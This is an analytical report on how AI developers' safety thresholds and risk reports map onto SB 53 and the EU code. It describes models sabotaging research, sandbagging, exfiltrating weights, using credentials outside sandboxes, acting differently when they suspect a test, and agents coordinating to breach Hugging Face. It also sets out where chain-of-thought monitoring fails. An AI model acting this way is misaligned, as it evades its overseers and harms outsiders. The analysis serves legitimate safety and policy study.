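The developers have a good reason for not specifying the harm, since a threshold tied to one harm would miss the others. A biologist can describe what an attack with a known pathogen would look like, but nobody can describe in the same detail what models several generations ahead will be able to do.

The drawback is that developers can't tell which safeguards they need just from knowing that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry at this level therefore cover threats from nearly every source: users backed by powerful states, thieves, malicious employees up to and including the chief executive, and the models themselves.

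### From faster research to catastrophe

The simplest way faster research could lead to catastrophe is by making every other danger arrive sooner. If models would otherwise be able to help design a new pathogen in four years, doubling the pace of progress would cut that to two. The harm would then come through the weapons pathway, with a human misuser, and wouldn't require a model to evade anyone. Earlier arrival isn't always worse, since vaccines and software defenses could also arrive sooner. Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) argues in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that developers should use each generation of AI to make the next one safer and easier to control. Whether that is enough depends on what limits the defense. AI may greatly speed up the discovery of a vaccine, but it can't speed up manufacturing and distribution as much.

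Google DeepMind warns that someone with a stolen research model and enough computing power could soon build models far more dangerous than the stolen one. It recommends less security for the acceleration level than for the automation level, partly because it expects the speedup to come from whole systems of models and workflows, which would make the weights alone less useful to a thief.

Oversight can also fall behind AI development. In OpenAI's example, a model generation that took about 20 weeks in 2024 would take four. If a thorough safety evaluation takes six weeks, a developer could finish three per generation at the old pace, but at the new pace the next model would be ready before the first evaluation ended. The developer must then wait, test less or rely on AI systems for the testing.

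The outcome could fall under any of the three pathways, or none. An undertested model might help a terrorist or get around controls that nobody had time to check. Or the staff might gradually stop understanding the research that their models produce, as the rail company in the earlier example stopped understanding its timetable. This loss of understanding could meet the EU's definition of loss of control even if the models followed every instruction, but it would be hard to call evasion.

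The route most closely connected with the evasion pathway is models shaping their successors. A model that does most of the research could influence how its developer trains the next one and what evidence the developer sees about its safety. In its May 2025 policy revision, Anthropic noted that the dangers behind its research threshold at the time generally involved AI systems "engaging in autonomous internal sabotage" and did not depend on anyone stealing the weights. If a model secretly gives its successor a goal of its own, it has evaded its developer in the ordinary sense. But a model could pass on a flaw by accident, for example by choosing training data with an error that neither it nor the staff noticed. The first model would not have evaded anyone, so the pathway would apply only if the successor later did.

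Finally, faster research could shift power between countries or companies. A government that feared falling permanently behind might attack a rival's data centers, and a company's leaders might use a large lead to take power for themselves. These harms could be enormous, but a war between states over AI would arise from the listed kinds of model conduct only if a model took part in one of those ways. If a company's leaders took power, the misuser might be the person responsible for the company's safety policy.

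### Crossing the threshold as a catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, a danger must be "foreseeable and material" to count as a catastrophic risk. Developers could hardly argue that harm from automated research is unforeseeable, since OpenAI's own framework describes how it could weaken human control. Materiality is harder to settle because the harm lies several uncertain steps away. For example, with invented figures for one year, a developer might estimate:

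- a 50% chance that progress doubles because of automation
- a 20% chance that, if so, its testing falls a full generation behind
- a 2% chance that an undertested model then evades control
- a 5% chance that the evasion causes harm above the statutory floor

The chance of the whole sequence is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The act does not specify whether a risk of that size is material. The estimate is sensitive to the middle steps, for which developers have the least data. If the chance of evasion were 20% instead of 2%, the result would be 1 in 1,000.

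Even a large risk is catastrophic under the act only if the harm would come from a single incident in which a model engages in listed conduct. Crossing the threshold is a change in what models can do or how fast the field is moving. Doubled progress is not such an incident, so crossing the threshold is not a catastrophic risk by itself. It is better understood as evidence that such incidents have become more likely.

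The model that crosses the threshold may not be the one that causes the harm. If a developer uses a research model to build a successor, and the successor evades control and kills 60 people, the developer's use of the first model arguably contributed materially to the deaths. The argument is much weaker if the developer publishes a method its research model discovered and a rival uses it to build the model that escapes. The first developer sped up the whole field, but a court might well consider that contribution too remote.

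A developer can still include a threshold for automated AI research in the framework that SB 53 requires, because the act covers capabilities that "could" pose a catastrophic risk. Such research can lead to conduct listed in the act by at least two routes, earlier development of weapons and sabotage of successor models. The threshold is much less useful for deciding whether a particular model already poses a catastrophic risk.

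### What the measurements show

Anthropic's earlier threshold, AI R&D-4, was much lower than the current one. It applied to a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling that out was becoming harder and needed more subjective assessments than the company would like. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

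Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped that threshold in version 3.0 of the policy. At the time, it was finding it hard to show that its models were still below the threshold. As GovAI explains, the new version kept only a test based on the higher of the two old research levels. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to produce an "affirmative case" at the lower level, showing how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

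The current threshold depends partly on the pace of AI progress, which is also hard to measure. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how fast algorithms for pre-training, the first stage of building a model, are improving. The estimate's 95% confidence interval spans roughly a factor of three. Anthropic is looking for a doubling, and a real one could be hard to distinguish from an error in the baseline. The post adds that recent leaps in ability have come from later stages of training, which researchers measure even less precisely.

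In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported results from a test with 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol but below the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. Astra also beat Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model, although OpenAI cautions that this does not demonstrate that it can run training at the largest scale. A few days later, Lehane wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today", but that agents could do some tasks that take skilled researchers several days.

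OpenAI had introduced this set of tests only when it launched Sol. Models were getting close to the top score on one older test, and another contained some problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. Replacing such tests is sensible, but it makes models harder to compare across generations, and a developer needs that comparison to tell whether progress has sped up.

Test scores are also difficult to convert into a pace of progress. A model could be excellent at finding bugs and poor at inventing new methods, and the threshold depends on how much each ability contributes to overall progress. None of OpenAI's tests measures that contribution.

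Suppose researchers spend half of a project thinking and debugging and the other half waiting for experiments. If AI makes the first half ten times as fast, the project takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the original time, a speedup of only 1.8. If choosing better experiments also halves the waiting, the time falls to 0.3 of the original and the speedup rises to 3.3. But if progress depends mainly on rare new methods that models can't invent, running ordinary projects 3.3 times as fast may do little to speed up progress overall. Depending on these assumptions, the same test results could put a developer above or below a threshold set at doubling the pace of progress.

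### Duties that depend on an uncertain measurement

A developer that waits for certainty that its models have crossed a threshold may act too late. METR tracks models' "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the models complete with a 50% success rate. According to the forum post on OpenAI's red line, this measure doubles about every 3.5 months. At that rate, if a developer takes seven months to recognize that its models have crossed the threshold, the models can handle tasks four times as long by the time the new safeguards begin. Tests that require a sustained speedup, such as the second part of OpenAI's Critical level, create this kind of delay.

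The phrase "observe or expect" lets Anthropic act earlier, and Zinner reported that the company relied on expectations about future models when it declared its threshold met in November. Acting on an expectation seems right because the evidence is so mixed. An unnecessary declaration takes some money and staff time, while a late one could leave the company without good logs or outside review when models are doing most of its research. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation, and a less cautious developer could use the same discretion to conclude that nothing unusual is coming.

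The duties also affect how a developer uses that discretion. GovAI reports that, under Anthropic's old policy, a higher threshold could require very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. The present duties are milder, which probably made the November declaration easier. OpenAI's Critical level, by contrast, requires a halt, the strongest response any of the three companies attaches to automated research. OpenAI would lose the most from that halt, and it also decides whether "superhuman" or "several months" applies.

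One remedy is to give that decision to someone else. The critique of OpenAI's red line notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category without outside evaluators in the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. It proposes a halt once METR's time horizon passes two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation. Lehane also calls for governments to develop common measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement, but proposes no number. A developer would find a fixed number much harder to dispute, but the number would miss whatever the underlying tasks fail to measure. A model might pass the two-month mark on long engineering projects while still being unable to invent a new training method, or it might speed up research dramatically through thousands of shorter tasks and never reach the mark.

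## Sabotage thresholds and the compliance frameworks

An AI research threshold measures how much of a developer's research a model can do. It does not show whether the model might work against the developer while doing that research, for example by weakening a safety test or hiding a flaw in the next model's training. Some developers have written sabotage thresholds to cover this danger. These thresholds depend on whether a widely trusted model could secretly undermine the work or oversight of the people relying on it.

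These thresholds have only recently begun to matter in practice. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) observed that the company's policy had so far come into force mainly for high-stakes human misuse. The pilot covered the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 and served as practice for obligations that might come later.

### Anthropic's sabotage threshold

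The sabotage row in Anthropic's policy is titled "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A model meets the threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed work and for subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the model could carry out sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe".

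Reliance and access depend on how the company uses the model rather than on what the model can do, which is probably why this column is headed "Capability or usage threshold". Suppose that in January a developer's engineers ask a model for code, and two people review everything it writes. By June, the same model merges its own code, runs the safety tests and drafts the reports on the results. Its weights have not changed, but it may have crossed the threshold. The developer could bring it back below the threshold by taking away some of that access. Restricting access in this way would not bring a model that can help design a pathogen back below a capability threshold, because the model keeps that ability wherever people run it.

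Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to models that major AI companies use extensively in their own work, where they might influence their successors. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe small-scale versions of this in high-stakes simulations, where AI agents covertly changed code and mislabeled transcripts to shape what happened later. If a developer trained its next model on such labels, the mislabeling could affect that model without any hacking. The simulations do not show how often this would happen in real work.

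The policy covers a model directed toward sabotage "either deliberately or inadvertently", and does not specify who does the directing. An employee might deliberately train a model to hide flaws in the company's safety research, or a training process that rewards passing tests might inadvertently teach a model to conceal failures. The threshold can therefore be met with or without a human misuser. The evasion pathway in the state laws could apply to both cases. In the first, the model does what the employee wants but still evades the developer, which is the company.

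Anthropic's threshold concerns a rise in the odds of a disaster, so it is hard to compare with the statutory floor of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. For example, Anthropic's threshold is meant to cover a model that quietly corrupts a company's safety research and thereby raises the chance of a global catastrophe in the next decade from 1% to 3%. This might not count under California's SB 53, because the deaths would have to arise from an incident in which a model evades control, and the eventual catastrophe might involve a different model years later. A model that evades its operator and causes a blackout in which 60 people die would pass California's floor, but it would probably not change the odds of a global catastrophe.

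The word "irreversibly" also limits what the threshold covers. Anthropic notes that irreversible sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed, because engineers who find a planted flaw can usually remove it. This is why the capacity for subterfuge is part of the threshold. The main exceptions are acts that people cannot undo even if they notice them at once, such as copying the weights to an outside server.

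Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that the model will not carry out this kind of sabotage. At first the argument can be simple and rest mostly on what the model cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to add access restrictions, code review, monitoring, and evidence that the model lacks the propensity to deceive or sabotage. Anthropic itself commits to less than it recommends. It promises regular reports on its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk, and it expects to meet the recommendation but does not guarantee that it will.

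### Google DeepMind's levels and xAI's limit

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework approaches misalignment through "instrumental reasoning", the ability to work out which steps would serve a goal, which might include avoiding oversight. A model reaches Level 1 if it is good enough at understanding its situation and getting around basic oversight that, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It reaches Level 2 if the company cannot rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. According to Future AGI (2026), a software vendor's comparison of safety policies, the April 2026 version covers both misalignment and resistance to shutdown, and adds "tracked capability levels" to give earlier warning.

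These levels depend on the model's abilities, not on how much access people have given it. The phrase "cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof on the company, which makes sense because a stealthy model might conceal how stealthy it is. Monitoring a model's written reasoning is a reasonable safeguard at Level 1 but, by definition, is no longer enough at Level 2. What should replace it is still a research problem.

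xAI took a different approach in its August 2025 risk management framework, which sets a number. The company accepts a model for release only if its dishonesty rate on a test called MASK is below 1 in 2. MASK first asks a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then puts it under pressure to say something else. For example, a model that has shown it knows about a product recall might have to answer a customer's question while acting as the manufacturer's publicist. If it denies the recall, the test counts that as a lie.

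This limit measures propensity directly, which the other developers' thresholds do not, and outsiders can check it. But it is very lenient, since a model that lied under pressure 49% of the time would pass. Much of what MASK counts as dishonesty is also obedience to instructions. In the September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often went along with instructions to assert things it knew to be false. A model that does this misleads the customer on the orders of the business that deployed it. The rate alone would not distinguish it from a model that lies to cover up its own mistakes, which would be far more worrying for anyone relying on it.

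### How a risk report makes its case

A sabotage threshold marks when a developer should worry, but most of the argument about how much to worry is in Anthropic's risk reports. Under its policy, Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers the company's released models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. That includes, at a minimum, any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The August 2026 report covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased system labeled "Model 2".

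Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, shows what kinds of evidence go into such a case:

- **Access:** where and how people use the model.
- **Propensity:** how earlier models behaved, and whether anything in the training tasks or data might have rewarded bad behavior.
- **Ability:** whether the model can reason without writing its reasoning down, keep a secret, and act carefully and decisively.

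A saboteur would probably need all of the abilities in the last group. A model that has to write out its plans would leave evidence even if it planned well, and a model that hides its plans would probably still get caught if it made clumsy mistakes. The update also considers "Goodharting", in which a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. If a developer keeps adjusting a model's training until it passes an alignment test, the result is no longer good evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

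The August report from Anthropic divides misalignment into kinds and makes a separate argument about each:

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's main claim | Would Anthropic prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, and present only in some contexts | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

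Nearly all of this depends on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the company's oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic has not seen covert sabotage and treats this as evidence that little is occurring. The strength of that evidence depends on how often Anthropic would notice sabotage if it occurred.

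Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that its model has a serious hidden flaw. If its monitoring would reveal such a flaw 90% of the time, a clean record lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If the model is good enough at hiding that monitoring would reveal the flaw only 20% of the time, the same clean record lowers the chance only to about 4%. So as a model gets better at hiding, a clean record becomes weaker evidence about its propensity, even if the propensity has not changed.

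Anthropic also treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. If a model plants ten flaws in a company's code, and reviewers have an independent 30% chance of noticing each one, they have about a 97% chance of noticing at least one. They can then look for the rest and repair the damage. If the model instead copies its weights to an outside server, a single attempt may be enough, and the same reviewers would miss it 70% of the time. The report's main examples of irreversible threats are self-exfiltration and a copy of the model that keeps running, unmonitored, inside the company. Both fit the evasion pathway closely, and the second happens entirely on the developer's own machines.

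"Diffuse sandbagging", in which a model puts slightly less than its full effort into many safety tasks, is harder to fit into any legal category. No single action gives an investigator evidence of sabotage, and the results look like a researcher's ordinary work. Anthropic claims that it would probably prevent a catastrophe from this too. Because a year of mediocre research is not an incident, the state laws would have trouble covering diffuse sandbagging whatever the outcome.

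In the report, Anthropic also considers people who might deliberately engineer misalignment, and rates this risk as low. This part of the assessment again involves a human misuser, along with arguments about how many people would want to do this and whether they could. The rest of the assessment does not depend on such a person.

### Outside reviews of the reports

Outside review matters because so much depends on judgment. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It also considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been public for weeks without major incidents.

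That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but a developer does not have it when deciding whether to give a new model access to internal systems. Weeks without a public incident are also better evidence about dramatic misbehavior by customers' copies than about slow sabotage within the developer's own research.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for the August report as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

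Anthropic's policy sets a higher standard for a full external review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and may publish anything except confidential information. At a minimum, the policy requires such a review when a report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic oversight body, can also request an external review of any report, though that review may stay private.

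### The assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's ratings of this risk have risen over the past year. The company rated it very low in its October 2025 pilot report and in its assessment of Mythos 5. In June 2026, it corrected a summary in the Mythos 5 system card from "low" to "very low". It then rated the risk low for Mythos 5.1 in September and for Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with the November rating. None of these ratings has a number attached, so outsiders cannot tell whether the step from "very low" to "low" means the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

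The assessment of Mythos 5.2 includes a test with clearer numbers. Anthropic ran the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often it used credentials or files from outside. Help Net Security (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, gives these results:

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
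|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The sandbox was so weak that escaping it took little skill, so the test mostly measures whether a model tries to escape, which capability tests leave out. By this measure, Mythos 5.2 is about one-thirteenth as likely as Mythos 5 to go beyond its limits. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is too small to mean much.

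A model that uses a password it found outside its sandbox has plausibly evaded its developer's control, even if it did so only to finish its task. Evasion does not require harm, and nobody was harmed in this test. The 3.1% is therefore an estimate of how often the model takes one step along the evasion pathway when that step is easy, not an estimate of catastrophic risk.

It doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary work either, where temptations are rarer. In its September card, Anthropic reported that certain problem actions by Mythos 5.1 had occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and that they served the user's task rather than an independent goal. Anthropic found no sandbagging or long-term deception. An outside tester did see the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as low in severity. Even at a rate just under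 0.01%, a company that monitored 100 million outputs (an invented figure) could expect almost 10,000 such actions.

### Models that suspect a test

These results are reassuring only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that in the institute's own testing, a pre-release version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

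A rough calculation shows why this matters. The 3.1% and the 96% come from different tests, but suppose both had come from the same one. The overall rate of misbehavior would then be an average of two unknown rates:

0.96 × (rate when suspicious) + 0.04 × (rate when not suspicious) = 0.031

If suspicion makes no difference, the model misbehaves in 3.1% of cases whether or not it suspects a test. But if it never misbehaves when it suspects a test, all of the misbehavior comes from the other 4% of cases, and the rate there is 0.031 ÷ 0.04, or about 78%. The overall result is compatible with both possibilities. It would be far more informative if the model had been suspicious in only half of the cases, because the rate in the other half could then be at most about 6%. An evaluator could look only at the cases where the model wasn't suspicious, but a test with 1,000 runs would have just 40 of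 them.

The 78% is an extreme case, and there is no particular reason to believe it. The meaning of "suspicious" also matters. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure from the Mythos 5.2 system card. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each transcript, and a judge scores how far the model treats the situation as a test and lets that shape a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. So the model may often notice that it could be in a test without changing its behavior much.

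As cheema points out, though, the system card gives little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of that effect. Awareness could make the model's choice better or worse. A developer could investigate this by running near-identical scenarios that differ in how realistic they seem, or by suppressing the internal signs of suspicion and checking whether the behavior changes.

Mythos 5 shows that a model can behave worse when it suspects a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK institute in July, the model attempted to attack real people outside the test. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of the evaluation. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly,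 it said that an attack would harm real people.

They recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that wrongly concludes that its victims are imaginary could hurt real people, so the bad behavior is still fairly strong evidence that the model is unsafe. Good behavior by a model that suspects it is in a simulation is only weak evidence that it is safe.

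It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The possible explanations are better training and greater awareness of being evaluated, which could both be true. The fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox test is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

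Monitoring real use avoids part of this problem because the model's work is not staged. The institute describes the usual method, in which one AI agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning text used to plan them. But the institute's pre-release testing indicates that several properties that make this review possible are weakening. Developers may therefore have to rely more on monitoring as their tests become less informative, even as monitoring becomes harder.

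### From the statutes to compliance frameworks

The thresholds and reports described so far belong to voluntary policies. The state laws require large developers to publish a framework on catastrophic risk as the laws define it, and some companies do this in a separate document. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The company said it would use the framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy would still set out what it considers best practice.

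The compliance framework covers cyber offense, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and "the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control". It sets tiers for assessing models in these categories. "Sabotage" is Anthropic's word and does not appear in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The term probably corresponds most closely to the act's duty to address models that circumvent oversight mechanisms during internal use. The September card for Mythos 5.1 reports tests under both documents.

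This separation matters legally because SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the act or face civil penalties. A company that broke a promise in its voluntary policy would not necessarily have violated its compliance framework. Developers therefore have a reason to put their more ambitious promises in the voluntary policy and to word the compliance framework cautiously. But a company can weaken or abandon a voluntary policy whenever it likes, and Anthropic praised the law because it prevents developers from quietly dropping such commitments.

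### How OpenAI defines loss of control

OpenAI's equivalent, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, is meant to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU code, and it combines their definitions. It starts with the EU code's definition, the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It then adds that this includes "evading the controls of a model developer or user" and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

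The combination is practical, but it changes what the parts mean. The investment firm whose unattended model tricked others into transferring $1.2 billion could have stopped the model at any time, so under the European definition alone it had arguably not lost control. In OpenAI's version, the same conduct counts as loss of control because it would be theft if a human did it. OpenAI puts autonomous cyberattacks, which SB 53 groups with these crimes, in a separate category for cyber offense.

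OpenAI also changes the statutory threshold by leaving out serious injuries, which SB 53 counts along with deaths. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 "fatalities" or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. If a model evaded its operator and poisoned a town's water, seriously injuring 60 people but killing none, the event would exceed the act's threshold but not OpenAI's. The omission may not matter much, since the figures are only an example of OpenAI's broader phrase, "severe harm." Still, a reader who relied on the framework to learn what the law covers would wrongly conclude that injuries don't count.

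### OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers

The framework has three tiers for loss of control, each combining a level of general ability with a level of deception or stealth. "Chain of thought" here means the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts.

| Tier | General ability | Deception and stealth | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex, multi-step tasks, but does not approach expert humans | Shows basic situational awareness when testers draw it out; deceives in "narrow, highly prompted scenarios" | Completes well-defined coding tasks; can understand that it is in an evaluation if prompted; may subtly underperform when instructed |
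| 2 | Broadly equivalent to an expert human on complex, sustained tasks, though with relative strengths and weaknesses | Can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring | Completes complex software projects; can insert subtle flaws that survive expert review; can find and exploit gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so" |
| 3 | Superior to the most expert humans on most complex projects; works autonomously for extended periods | Understands its situation and hides its actions so well that monitoring, even of its chain of thought, would not reliably show whether it is evading human control | Outperforms leading experts on diverse, open-ended projects; avoids detection while carrying out detailed plans; can acquire resources against active countermeasures |

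Tier 3 closely resembles Google DeepMind's Level 2, but the boundary between Tiers 2 and 3 is hard to locate. If a Tier 2 model can reliably evade chain-of-thought monitoring, then such monitoring presumably cannot reliably detect its evasion, which is part of the description of Tier 3. The two tiers must therefore differ mostly in general ability. A model that outperforms most experts but is bad at hiding what it does is also hard to place, because its ability suggests Tier 3 while its lack of stealth suggests Tier 1.

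The tiers use the phrases "when instructed" and "if incentivized to do so", so they describe a model's abilities regardless of whether it is inclined to use them. OpenAI's voluntary framework comes closer to measuring propensity because it defines two of its research categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, by both ability and propensity. But research categories have no thresholds that could delay a release. Among OpenAI's graded levels, the ones that deal most directly with deception are therefore the largely exploratory ones in the compliance framework.

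Reaching a tier also has no fixed consequence. OpenAI says it adapts its safeguards to a model's capability and deployment, and will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. It treats the results of its capability tests as a lower bound to allow for some uncertainty. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. This would be important for Tiers 2 and 3, because a model that met their descriptions could hide the evidence.

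The tiers leave out cases like the rail company whose obedient timetable system nobody understood. OpenAI's definition, which follows the EU's, would arguably cover that case because the staff could no longer reliably direct or modify the system. But the model did not need stealth and deceived no one, so a developer could truthfully place it in Tier 1 and still be responsible for a model that people had lost control of.

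Internal use is another gap. California's law requires OpenAI's framework to cover the risk of a model circumventing oversight, but OpenAI applies its processes to models it has deployed externally and only "in some cases internally." The framework's introduction does not specify which cases. This could be reasonable if it excludes only weak or isolated models, but it lets the company decide when the law's most direct duty on evading oversight applies.

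### Other developers

SB 53 does not require a separate document, so a developer can comply through its main safety policy. The closest equivalents to OpenAI's tiers are the instrumental reasoning levels at Google DeepMind and the MASK limit at xAI. The MASK limit is much narrower than either statutory phrase, because a model could score as perfectly honest on MASK and still have enough access and ability to disable its own monitoring.

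Meta had more to change, because its voluntary policy covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, as METR found in December 2025. A framework limited to those risks would not satisfy SB 53's requirement on internal use. In July 2025, Meta also declined to sign the EU code, which would have required it to assess loss of control for its most capable models.

### The thresholds compared

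Each type of threshold leaves out something that the evasion pathway covers. Anthropic's sabotage threshold comes closest to that pathway for a model inside its developer's own systems, but it describes a much graver harm than the statute does. It also gives little guidance about a model that defies a customer, unless the customer is something like a government department that has come to depend on the model. Of the thresholds in the table, only xAI's includes propensity in its definition, and it covers only lying under pressure. Anthropic considers propensity afterward, in its risk reports. In the last column, "evasion inside the company" means a model getting around its developer's control without leaving the developer's systems.

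| Threshold | Does it need a misuser? | Does it state a harm? | Does it measure propensity? | Does it cover evasion inside the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse thresholds | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Autonomy thresholds | No | Sometimes; OpenAI's research category does | No | Only in part, since they mainly concern copying and survival |
| AI research thresholds | No | No specific one | No | Not directly, though sabotage of successor models is one reason for having them |
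| Anthropic's sabotage threshold | No, but it includes one | Yes, higher odds of a global catastrophe | Not in the threshold, but the risk reports do | Yes |
| Google DeepMind's instrumental reasoning levels | No | Only the undermining of human control | No | Yes |
| xAI's MASK limit | No | No | Yes, for lying under pressure | No |
| OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers | No | Not in the tiers, but the framework has a general floor | No | In some cases |

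## Incidents of 2026 tested against the definitions

Between April and July 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into the computer systems of organizations unconnected to the tests the models were taking. The damage was far below the severity threshold in the state laws, but these events test the definitions better than invented cases do, because the models did things nobody had wanted and harmed outsiders.

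The same questions apply to each event. Did any human intend harm, and had anyone told the model to attack something? Whose control did the model leave, and how much harm followed? Was the event a critical safety incident, and had the model crossed any developer threshold for the danger beforehand?

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that copies of these models, each working on its own task, began leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, although OpenAI had permitted neither. One team noticed some of this activity in late May. After an outage in early July, security staff repaired the affected software without knowing how much the models were communicating, and OpenAI resumed testing the models' hacking skills.

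To measure those skills fully, OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it uses in its products. The models soon restored their message board. Some that were stuck on a very hard set of problems searched other companies' systems for the answers. Over several days they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers, and took some private data and credentials. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and on July 21 the company disclosed that its models were responsible.

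No human misused the models. They had instructions to hack, but only within the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that nobody had told them to leave the test environment or break into another company.

The conduct fits two of the three statutory pathways. The models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and they got around their developer's restrictions, which is evasion even on a narrow reading. The event fell short of a statutory catastrophe only because of its size. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products, and described Hugging Face's losses as data and credentials, without a dollar figure. Under the EU definition, OpenAI had arguably lost control for a time, since its staff could not reliably direct models whose activities they did not know about, though they could still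 shut the models down once they found out.

OpenAI has not named any threshold that gave advance warning of the danger. The company's concern that Astra, a different model, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity became public only in August (Fortune, 2026). Relying on any capability threshold for hacking is circular, because a developer has to test a model to find out whether it has crossed the threshold, and in this case the models did the damage during the test.

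The warnings that did exist came from observing the models' behavior. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, had it been running on these tests. The company also found that the models' propensity to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's instructions and software. A developer that measured this propensity only in the finished product would therefore have badly underestimated it in the laboratory.

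The earlier arithmetic for models acting without a misuse actor treated each attempt as independent, but these attempts were not. According to Mission Local, around 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Agents passed on discoveries and sometimes adopted one another's goals. In one case, an agent that had hesitated to run unauthorized code went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board. Other agents refused to take part. The tasks also made the attempts cluster, since 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

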